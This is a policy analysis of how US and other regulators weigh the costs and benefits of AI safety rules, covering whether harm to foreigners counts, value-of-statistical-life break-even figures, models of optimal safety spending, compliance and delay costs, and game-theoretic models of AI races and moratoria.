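The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force. President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), on 31 January 2025. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *EO Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, the order rescinded the Biden administration's update. On 12 February, OMB issued memorandum M-25-15 to rescind the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB's list of memoranda contains no further change to the circular up to late June 2026.

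An agency can estimate how an AI rule would benefit people in Brazil or Australia. It must show that estimate beside the main result, and can't use it to turn a net domestic loss into a net gain in the main result.

### The case for counting everyone

LawAI, a legal research institute, in effect applied the prisoner's dilemma to cost-benefit analysis in its comment to OMB on the draft circular. It argued that problems such as pandemics and climate change need international regulatory cooperation, and that resources go where they do the most good only if all countries consider global costs and benefits. The comment doesn't discuss AI, but its argument about pandemics would also apply to one caused with AI's help.

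LawAI argued that counting harm abroad is good for Americans too, which is the most persuasive argument to a government that answers to American voters. But that benefit depends on other countries doing the same. If country A counts harm to country B's residents and B never does the same for A, A helps B and gets nothing in return. That may still be worth doing, but A's analysts shouldn't record it as a gain for A.

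In the two-country example, A loses $4 billion by acting alone and gains $2 billion if B follows, so it comes out ahead on average only if the chance of B following is more than two in three. This assumes that B wouldn't have acted anyway. An analyst who simply adds B's $6 billion to the benefits reaches a favourable result without considering that chance.

There is also a moral argument for counting harm abroad, which is that a death abroad is as bad as a death at home, and the foreigner who dies had no vote in the country that chose the rule. The 2023 circular did not adopt this argument. Someone who accepts it should want harm to foreigners included in the main analysis even if no other government reciprocates.

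### The case for putting domestic effects first

Some of the best-informed critics of the 2023 circular objected less to counting effects abroad than to letting agencies leave out domestic ones. Susan Dudley, who had run OIRA under a Republican administration, called the draft's reasons for counting effects on foreigners "generally reasonable" in her comment on it (Dudley 2025, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*). But she found it unjustified to let an agency show global effects without the domestic ones. She wrote that agencies should not inflict net harm on the United States to benefit other countries "while hiding that fact from the public".

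Her other reason is fairness within the country, because a global total doesn't show which Americans pay. Dudley's example is climate policy, where higher energy costs fall hardest on poorer households, and policymakers should know whether those households are subsidising people abroad. An AI safety rule would presumably spread its costs differently, mostly over investors and business customers, but policymakers should still know whether those groups are subsidising people abroad.

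OMB accepted part of this. The draft had allowed an agency to omit domestic figures if it thought they would be "misleading or confusing". OMB dropped that exception from the final text but kept the one for effects that an agency can't separate accurately. Dudley later said the final circular was largely unchanged, which is fair as a general description but leaves out this concession.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who reviewed the draft for OMB, argued for a firmer rule in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025). He said the primary analysis should always be of benefits to the United States. The stated purpose of a statute is often to benefit "the Nation", so an agency that maximises the world's welfare may be pursuing a goal that Congress never gave it. An agency's lawyers would probably find this the most serious objection to a global analysis.

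Viscusi also defined domestic benefits broadly. He included the value to Americans of any action that American policy prompts in other countries, and the value Americans place on the well-being of people elsewhere. Where global effects are large, as with climate change, he wanted agencies to report those as well.

The two camps disagree less than the political fight over the circular suggests. Both would let an agency report a domestic total and a global one, and both would count reciprocity. They disagree about which total should come first and whether an agency may ever leave out the domestic one. Reporting both is better because it takes little extra work once an agency has the estimates, and it makes clear when the case for a rule depends on benefits to foreigners.

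That still leaves the cases where nobody can produce a credible domestic figure. The biggest fight over standing was about one of them.

### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies multiply it by the number of tonnes a rule would prevent. A tonne warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, so most of the damage from American emissions falls outside the United States.

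| Administration | Whose damage | Dollars per tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | The world's | About 50 |
| Trump, first term | The United States' | About 7 |
| Biden, from 2021 | The world's | 51 |
| Biden, Environmental Protection Agency from 2023 | The world's | 190 |

The first two figures are the most informative to compare, because most of the difference between them comes from whether they count harm abroad. The Government Accountability Office reported both in 2020, in 2018 dollars and with future damage discounted at 3% a year. The Trump administration also published a figure of about $1, using a discount rate of 7%. The rise to $190 came from newer models and a lower discount rate, not from a change in whose harm was counted.

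Suppose a climate rule costs $20 for each tonne of emissions it prevents and has no other benefits. If regulators count global damage of $50 a tonne, the rule has a net benefit of $30 a tonne. If they count only domestic damage of $7 a tonne, it has a net cost of $13. Among such rules, the choice between global and domestic damage changes the result only for those that cost between $7 and $50 a tonne.

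OMB also explained in the 2023 circular that the available models could produce only an "unreasonably incomplete underestimate" of the damage to Americans, because they mostly left out damage abroad that reaches Americans through markets and through its effects on US interests. OMB therefore used the global figure, partly as a proxy for the domestic one. The omission is a good reason to distrust the $7 figure, but it isn't evidence that the true domestic figure is close to $50.

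Reciprocity could close the gap in theory. Each tonne that another country cuts in response also saves Americans about $7, so six extra tonnes abroad for every tonne at home would bring the domestic benefit to $49. The United States emits roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so if every other country matched its cuts in proportion, they would together cut about seven tonnes for each American tonne. In the economist David Kotchen's model of this kind of incentive, a country can want all countries, including itself, to use a carbon value above its own domestic damage, because it gains from the others' cuts. But complete matching is the best case, and actual climate policy has fallen far short of it.

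The courts did not settle whether the global or the domestic-only figure is correct. In 2016 a federal appeals court let the Energy Department count global damage when it set efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. In 2020 a federal district court in California struck down the repeal of limits on methane from public lands, partly because the government had used a domestic-only figure. Judges wanted a defensible reason for the choice, and the domestic-only figure was harder to defend in court.

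In May 2025 the second Trump administration mostly avoided choosing between a domestic and a global figure for climate damage by telling agencies not to put a price on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law requires one. By then, the policy on counting harm abroad had changed with every change of party for a decade, so a company planning a twenty-year investment could not rely on either figure. An AI rule that passed a cost-benefit test only because it counted benefits abroad would be just as vulnerable to the next election.

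### European and British practice

Under the European Commission's Better Regulation guidelines, officials should consider a proposal's effects on countries outside the Union, especially developing ones. The EU's treaties also require it to take account of development goals in any policy likely to affect developing countries. But the guidelines include no rule for weighing a euro of harm in Kenya against a euro of harm in Spain, and officials can meet the requirement with a few paragraphs of description.

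Britain's Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising policies, measures value to UK society. Under its 2003 edition, which was more explicit about foreigners, departments were to quantify significant effects on non-UK residents separately. They were also generally not to proceed with a proposal that had a net cost to the UK, even if it had a net benefit overall. This is close to Viscusi's position, except that his does not include the second rule.

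The UK also accounts for catastrophe in its discount rate, which is unusual. LawAI points out that the rate includes an allowance for events so devastating that they would eliminate all returns from a policy. The allowance makes future benefits count for less, because there may be nobody left to enjoy them. It doesn't include the benefit of a rule that would make such an event less likely, so an analyst would have to estimate that benefit separately.

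None of the three systems forbids an estimate of harm abroad, and none makes one routine.

### How much this matters for AI

Whether regulators count harm abroad has mattered little so far for frontier AI, because legislators rather than agencies wrote the main laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws, so they didn't go through OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In Europe, the Commission published an impact assessment with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, so the assessment didn't cover them. Nobody had to show that the benefits of these rules, at home or abroad, exceeded the costs.

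The nearest American example is the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule for AI developers. Even at $200 an hour, the estimated 5,000 hours of paperwork a year would cost $1 million, far below the $100 million threshold for the fullest analysis. A light AI rule could escape a serious study of its benefits because it costs so little, unless the agency judged its effect on safety large enough to count. To address this, LawAI proposed treating any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk as significant, whatever its cost.

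#### Does the analysis ever stop a rule?

Evidence available in mid-2024 suggests that regulators seldom count harm abroad when they judge a safety rule. Agencies withdrew about 6% of the rules they sent to OIRA, though not all of those withdrawals concerned costs and benefits. OIRA formally returned fewer than 1%. The economists Hahn and Tetlock surveyed the research in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had had little impact on regulatory decisions. Many analyses were a few pages of description that the agency wrote after it had decided what to do.

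Courts were a greater danger to rules. About 30% of the rules that opponents challenged in court failed, and by one measure the first Trump administration lost about 90% of its cases. But most challenges concerned procedure or legal authority, and judges seldom examined the substance of the economic analysis. Cass Sunstein, a former head of OIRA, has speculated that even a $600 million rule to prevent a financial crisis would survive without a dollar estimate of its benefits, as long as the agency explained why it couldn't produce one. An AI regulator that couldn't estimate benefits in dollars could presumably give a similar explanation.

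These figures probably understate the influence of cost-benefit analysis. They leave out rules that an agency weakened before review, or never proposed, because it expected OIRA to object. They also come from a period when the White House mostly wanted new rules. Dudley argues that judges have become less willing to defer to agencies since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which required courts to interpret statutes for themselves. She thinks this makes a sound analysis more valuable in court.

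Since 2025, the larger obstacle has been a limit that covers a rule's costs but not its benefits. Executive Order 14192, as quoted in Harvard EELP's *Trump Administration Issues Deregulatory Order Undermining Agency Decision Making*, requires an agency that proposes a new rule to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, unless the law prohibits this. The total added cost of all new rules must also be "significantly less than zero". In the two-country example, the limit would count the rule's cost of 10 but neither of the two benefits of 6. An AI safety rule would need offsetting repeals even if all its benefits were domestic. While the limit applies, giving foreigners standing would by itself do little to get such a rule through.

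#### What an AI analysis would have to settle

Whether regulators count harm abroad would matter more under an administration that wanted to adopt and justify AI rules. It would change the result only for rules whose costs exceed their domestic benefits but not their worldwide benefits.

An agency that wanted to count harm to foreigners in its main analysis could borrow the arguments from climate policy, but they fit AI less well. Domestic and foreign harm are hard to separate in some cases, such as an epidemic that spreads everywhere. They are easy to separate in others, such as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, which hurt Australia. Counting that breach as a proxy for harm to Americans would be hard to justify, although it revealed a weakness in OpenAI's controls that could just as well have hurt an American agency.

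AI also has no unit comparable to a tonne of emissions. Climate analysts start with a physical quantity that governments can measure, then estimate the harm using models they have debated for decades. The harm from an AI model depends on who uses it and which safeguards it has, and data are scarce. If an agency gave a global figure to the nearest billion, most of it would be guesswork.

The reciprocity argument also needs more evidence for AI safety rules than for carbon rules, because governments can estimate one another's emissions from fuel use and satellite data but can't easily see whether a foreign lab has run a safety test properly. An agency that claims its rule will induce other governments to follow should name them and explain why it expects them to.

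Some have proposed that agencies also count a rule's effect on American technological competitiveness. The proposal has merit, because a safety rule can do real domestic harm by reducing the American lead over rivals. The 2023 circular also included strategic interests. But an agency that counts only the harm from delay treats foreigners merely as competitors, so it should count the benefits of delay too. If it assumes that Chinese labs will exploit an American delay, it should also ask whether those labs would slow down if American ones did, and whether an accident caused by haste would hurt Americans.

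As a modest first step, the agency could estimate the domestic effects, describe the foreign ones by type of harm, and state how large the foreign effects would need to be to change the decision. The 2003 circular currently allows all of this.

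## Would the benefits at home alone pay for AI safety?

The domestic benefits alone would probably pay for measures against the worst AI risks. A catastrophe that killed people everywhere would kill Americans too, and US agencies value American lives so highly that a very small reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe can justify spending billions of dollars a year. A government can reach this conclusion without giving any weight to foreigners or the distant future.

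Domestic benefits cover much less of the cost of AI safety when the harm would fall mostly abroad, or when a safety measure drives risky work to other countries. Some measures would benefit the world by more than they cost but are too expensive for any one country to fund alone.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total amount a large group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death that together prevent one expected death. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL isn't the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

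Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from surveys and from behaviour, such as the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The current version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

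### A break-even calculation

This calculation is an illustration, not an official or published estimate. Suppose a safety rule costs the United States $10 billion a year and guards against a harm that would kill all 340 million residents. At $14.2 million each, their lives are worth about $4,800 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of that harm by about 2 in a million ($10 billion divided by $4,800 trillion).

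The VSL is a price for small risks like this one, so it applies here even though nobody could pay the total, which is more than 150 times what the country produces in a year. The rule costs each resident about $29 a year. It passes if the average resident would pay that much to lower their yearly risk of death by 2 in a million, and the official VSL implies that they would.

The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States. If the analyst counts all of them at the American value, the threshold falls to about 1 in 12 million.

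Now take a smaller harm that would kill 1,000 people at home and 20,000 abroad.

| Harm | Whose deaths count | Value of the deaths | Cut in yearly chance that justifies $10 billion a year | Cut that justifies $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | US residents | $4,800 trillion | 2 in a million | 2 in 100 million |
| Everyone dies | The world | $116,000 trillion | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 1.2 billion |
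| 21,000 die, 1,000 of them at home | US residents | $14.2 billion | 70 percentage points | 0.7 points |
| 21,000 die, 1,000 of them at home | The world | $298 billion | 3.4 points | 0.03 points |

For the smaller harm, whether the rule passes can depend on whose benefits count (standing). Suppose the $10 billion rule lowers the harm's yearly chance from 15% to 5%. The rule fails if only Americans count, because the benefit is $1.4 billion a year. It passes if everyone counts, because the benefit is about $30 billion. For the harm that kills everyone, standing matters only if the rule cuts the risk by between 1 in 12 million and 2 in a million. Hardly anyone could claim to know that a rule's effect falls in that range.

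The worldwide figures use the American value for a foreigner's life. Malik, Matsuura and colleagues estimated values for the member states of the World Health Organization from national income per person, so people in poorer countries got lower values. If the lives of the 20,000 foreigners were valued at a tenth of the American figure, the rule's worldwide benefit would be only $4.3 billion a year, and the rule would fail the cost-benefit test even with everyone's benefits counted.

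### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis

The fullest argument that domestic benefits suffice comes from Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They wrote it partly against a common argument for preventing catastrophes, that human extinction would deprive an enormous number of future people of good lives. They think that argument proves too much. It would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule cuts in risk, and voters would never accept them. Shulman and Thornley instead apply ordinary US cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people:

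1. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk over the next 100 years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% per decade.
2. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The average American therefore has about a 1% risk of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
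3. They list measures such as better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear agreements and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. A cut of that size saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the government's range at the time, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
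5. To be cautious, they assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

The benefit is still more than 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per statistical life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

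The estimated cut in risk is the weakest part of the calculation because it is a judgement unsupported by data. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This seems plausible for a $400 billion programme, but a sceptic cannot check it.

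The result is also weaker evidence about AI than about pandemics, which account for most of the spending. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, that sum would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk of catastrophe by only about 15 in a million. But the money would fund research and policy work, and their analysis doesn't cover the other costs of a rule that delays a new model.

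They also offer a calculation that doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. The same reasoning could support safeguards that stop an AI model from helping a novice make a virus, if AI adds enough to the risk.

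Even on these figures, self-interest would not justify every worthwhile safety measure. Shulman and Thornley describe one that would also cut risk by 0.1 points but cost $1 trillion. On their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a group of countries that split the bill. Likewise, in the two-country example, neither country would pay 10 to prevent 6 worth of harm at home.

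Concern for others can count in a domestic analysis if citizens are willing to pay for it. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, that would justify $1.65 billion of annual spending. Shulman and Thornley apply this approach to shelters that would help civilisation recover from a catastrophe, but it could also cover Americans' concern for foreigners. The analyst should then also count what Americans would pay to spare foreigners the costs of a rule, or the benefits will look too large.

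### Jones's model of how much to spend

Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, asks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* how much of its income a society should spend on preventing AI from killing everyone. The paper starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of the people at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

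In the model, one person stands for the whole population and divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. After a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with a probability δ(x) that falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of life for someone who survives, and β discounts the future. Spending should rise until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the extra safety is worth. Jones rearranges this condition to give s, the share of income to spend on safety:

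s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries deliberately low figures. Dividing a VSL of $10 million by average consumption of $56,000 gives a v of about 180. With η at 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.018, so the society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

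This shortcut treats η as fixed, although it depends on how much the society already spends. The full model instead uses the formula

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Without spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α sets how quickly it does so. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and α is set so that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

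| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Only the last row includes future generations. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs, it was zero.

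Spending nothing is best if the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. In Jones's approximation, this happens when ξ × T × W is less than 1, where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline, with an initial risk of 1%, gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, and the best level of spending is about 16% of GDP. If the initial risk is 0.1% and everything else stays the same, the product is 0.3 and the best level is zero.

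Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones says he can't give the exact number, only that it is far above current spending. The case for spending far more is convincing if his 1% risk is roughly right, but nobody has measured how well such spending would work. Shulman and Thornley put annual spending on preventing an AI catastrophe below $100 million, so $310 billion would be more than 3,000 times as much. Useful projects and qualified researchers would probably run out long before that. The model supports a large increase better than it supports any particular budget.

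### What compliance costs

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act vary widely, largely because they cover different products. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Germany's Federal Statistical Office expected compliance for a "high-risk" system, the law's category for sensitive uses such as hiring, to cost roughly $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. These sums could hurt a small company. The 17% estimate dates from before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models.

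Sums like these are small next to the cost of training a frontier model. Training at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations costs around $100 million, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). The German first-year total of $700,000 would be 0.7% of that. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars and reports projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. On a $1 billion model, $700,000 is 0.07%. Both shares fall within The Future Society's estimated range.

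AI safety rules impose costs on few companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The drafters of the EU Code of Practice wanted its safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies at a time, according to interface, a European think tank, although the EU AI Act's computing threshold then covered about 33 models.

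Neither state appears to have published an estimate of what its frontier law costs developers. A California Legislature fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's own costs and lists several as unknown, including the cost of enforcing the law's whistleblower protections. The closest substitute is the official estimate for the proposed federal reporting rule, which is 333 hours per company. Rinehart asked three chatbots to check that figure and got 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. He also quotes a technology executive's estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 per company each year. None of this is strong evidence, but it shows how high the critics' figures go.

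Suppose that a frontier law costs each of 15 labs $10 million a year, about twelve times the executive's top figure, for a total of $150 million. At the official VSL, the law would pay for itself by preventing 11 American deaths a year, or one accident with 53 American deaths every five years. This calculation excludes benefits to people abroad, and the law could prevent that many deaths even if AI poses no risk of human extinction.

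Rules for ordinary businesses are another matter. Rinehart describes California privacy rules that could cover up to 52,326 companies, with official first-year costs of $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions. (His own ten-year totals for the two, $22 billion to $35 billion, seem far too high, since the official annual figures he quotes add up to less than $4 billion.)

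Labs might still skip cheap precautions unless a law requires them. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has less reason to prevent damage that would exceed its assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds signs of this problem among frontier developers.

### What delay costs

The critics' best case is about opportunity cost, or what a society gives up by choosing one thing over another. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the products and inventions AI regulation prevents are, over time, a larger loss than its administrative costs and the output lost in the short run. Like electricity, AI can improve work in almost every industry, so restricting it could slow progress in fields as different as drug development and manufacturing. These missing inventions can't be counted, and an analysis that adds up only compliance hours will leave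 them out.

Cato considers laws that regulate models themselves the greatest threat. Its main example is Colorado's law, which makes developers and users of AI identify and reduce harms in advance. The state's governor feared it would deter the industry. Cato also worries that states will pass conflicting laws and that large states will in effect set the rules for small ones. These are good objections to broad laws on the use of AI, but they apply less to a law like SB 53, which binds only a few developers.

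Cato cites projections by Goldman Sachs and others that AI could raise world GDP by 2% to 10% within a few years. If AI raised US GDP, now about $31 trillion, by the same percentage, postponing the whole gain by a month would cost roughly $52 billion to $258 billion. At the official VSL, that delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of everyone's death by 11 to 53 in a million. Holding back one new model for a month costs much less, because people can keep using the old ones.

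Delay can also lead to deaths. If new medicines developed with AI would save 10,000 Americans a year, getting them a month later would mean about 830 more deaths, a loss valued at $12 billion. Jones found in earlier work that if AI lowers mortality, a society may rationally accept quite a large risk of catastrophe to get it. But that result depends on the alternatives. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* allows for economic growth that doesn't come from AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risk. It also considers pausing deployment to work on safety, after which society would still get the medicines.

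Delay also shrinks the United States' lead over China. If that lead is six months, one extra month of testing before every release would take up a sixth of it, or a third if the lead is only three months. The loss stays at one month if the lab works on its next model during testing, because every release is then one month later than it would otherwise have been. If the lab has to stop all work during each test and releases four models a year, it loses four months every year, and a six-month lead is gone in eighteen months. A rule's effect on the lead therefore depends heavily on whether it delays releases or all development, and a requirement to publish a safety framework need not delay either.

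It is much harder to estimate what a one-month lead is worth. The lead may have military value, and it may give a careful developer time to test before a less careful one catches up. If losing that time raises the chance of catastrophe by more than the extra test lowers it, the test makes Americans less safe.

### Disputed risk estimates

Ord's 10% for AI is one philosopher's judgement. Shulman and Thornley cite similar estimates, including a survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. They also call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and note that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. Jones's baseline of 1% is lower than most of these figures, but even an estimate of 0.1% would not be obviously wrong.

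A break-even calculation shows how much a rule must reduce the risk to justify its cost, without needing a total. But nobody can measure a reduction of 2 in a million either, and a supporter could claim one for almost any rule. An opponent could also claim that the same rule raises the risk by 2 in a million, perhaps by helping a careless rival, in which case it would do $10 billion of harm a year. Huge stakes therefore can't justify a rule without evidence about how it would work, such as tests that have found dangerous capabilities before release. The lack of such evidence is a serious problem for expensive rules, but less so for frontier laws that could pay for themselves by preventing 11 deaths a year.

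An analysis for the California State Assembly quotes a warning that early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible if AI capabilities advance suddenly. Both risks favour starting with cheap measures that produce evidence, such as incident reporting.

Officials can also decide not to put a value on uncertain deaths. In January 2026, the EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles because of uncertainty in the estimates. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) points out that this in effect gave them no monetary value. The evidence on AI catastrophe is far weaker than the evidence on air pollution, so an agency that took the same approach to AI could easily leave out most of a safety rule's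 benefits, including the lives of its own citizens.

### When risky work moves abroad

Leakage raises every threshold above. If leakage cancels a third of the $10 billion rule's effect, the rule must cut the risk by 3 in a million before leakage, instead of 2. If it cancels nine tenths, the rule must cut the risk by about 21 in a million before leakage. If the work moves to labs so careless that the total risk rises, the rule fails however highly the government values its citizens' lives.

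Jones's model can show the same effect, although he doesn't use it this way. American spending may be unable to remove risk that comes from foreign labs, so that risk lowers φ. When φ falls from 50% to 20%, the best level of spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to 5.9%, and at 10% it is zero. The domestic case therefore depends on how much of the risk the government can reduce, by regulating labs at home or by paying for research that labs elsewhere would use.

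This makes the case stronger for the United States than for most countries. A country of 10 million people that spent $10 billion a year would need to cut the risk by about 70 in a million to break even, even at the American VSL. It also probably has no frontier labs to regulate. It might still pay its share of a joint programme, because a share of $100 million a year would break even if the programme cut the risk by 0.7 in a million.

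Leakage is also a smaller problem for safety research than for slowing down, because Americans become safer when a Chinese lab adopts a safety method that American researchers have published, but not when it takes up work that American labs have slowed. Neither Shulman and Thornley nor Jones models how foreign labs and governments would respond, so their results support funding safety research more directly than slowing down unilaterally.

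## When is restraint in a state's own interest?

Restraint is in a state's own interest if its leaders think losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with losing the race, and if slowing down would lower the risk. In most formal models, a state needs to fear a catastrophe much more to slow down alone than to slow down alongside a rival.

These models come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A modeller lists the players, their options and the value of every outcome to each player, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. The two-country example above is a simple model of this kind. In a race, unlike in that example, the harm depends on who develops the technology first, because everyone's safety depends on the winner's precautions.

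### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out an early model that later ones build on. (A journal published it in 2016.) It works as follows:

1. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
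2. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
3. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Lowering safety also raises the risk of disaster by ε if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(e × n), so each team chooses that safety level, or total safety if the number exceeds 1. If there are two teams and μ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety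 level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

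Extra rivals raise the risk in every row, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner among five teams is rarely weak.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

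"Racing to the Precipice" finds, surprisingly, that teams are safest when none of them knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

The model can't represent a government that dreads its rival's victory but fears an AI disaster far more because it thinks one could kill its own population. In the model, a disaster is worse than a rival's safe success whenever enmity (e) is below 1, but the difference shrinks as enmity grows. When e is 1, both outcomes are worth 0, so a team that expects to lose has no further reason to avoid disaster.

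### Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when a state would gain by pausing work on artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Critics of a moratorium say that each state would do better to carry on while the others stop. The paper allows for the possibility that a catastrophe would be much worse than losing the race, even for a state that gets nothing if it loses.

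The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. But the mathematics is short enough to check, and the thresholds below follow from the payoff formula.

The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to pause or race. Four quantities describe their situation:

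- **Capability gap (Δ):** the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth. At parity it is 0.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much better it is to win than to lose. At 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and at 1 the loser gets nothing.
- **Cost of lost control (C):** what each state loses if anyone's ASI escapes control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. It can exceed 1.
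- **Uncertainty (σ):** how loosely capability determines the winner. If σ is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

In Roussel and colleagues' formula, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures uncertainty about which one. They describe it, however, as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible.

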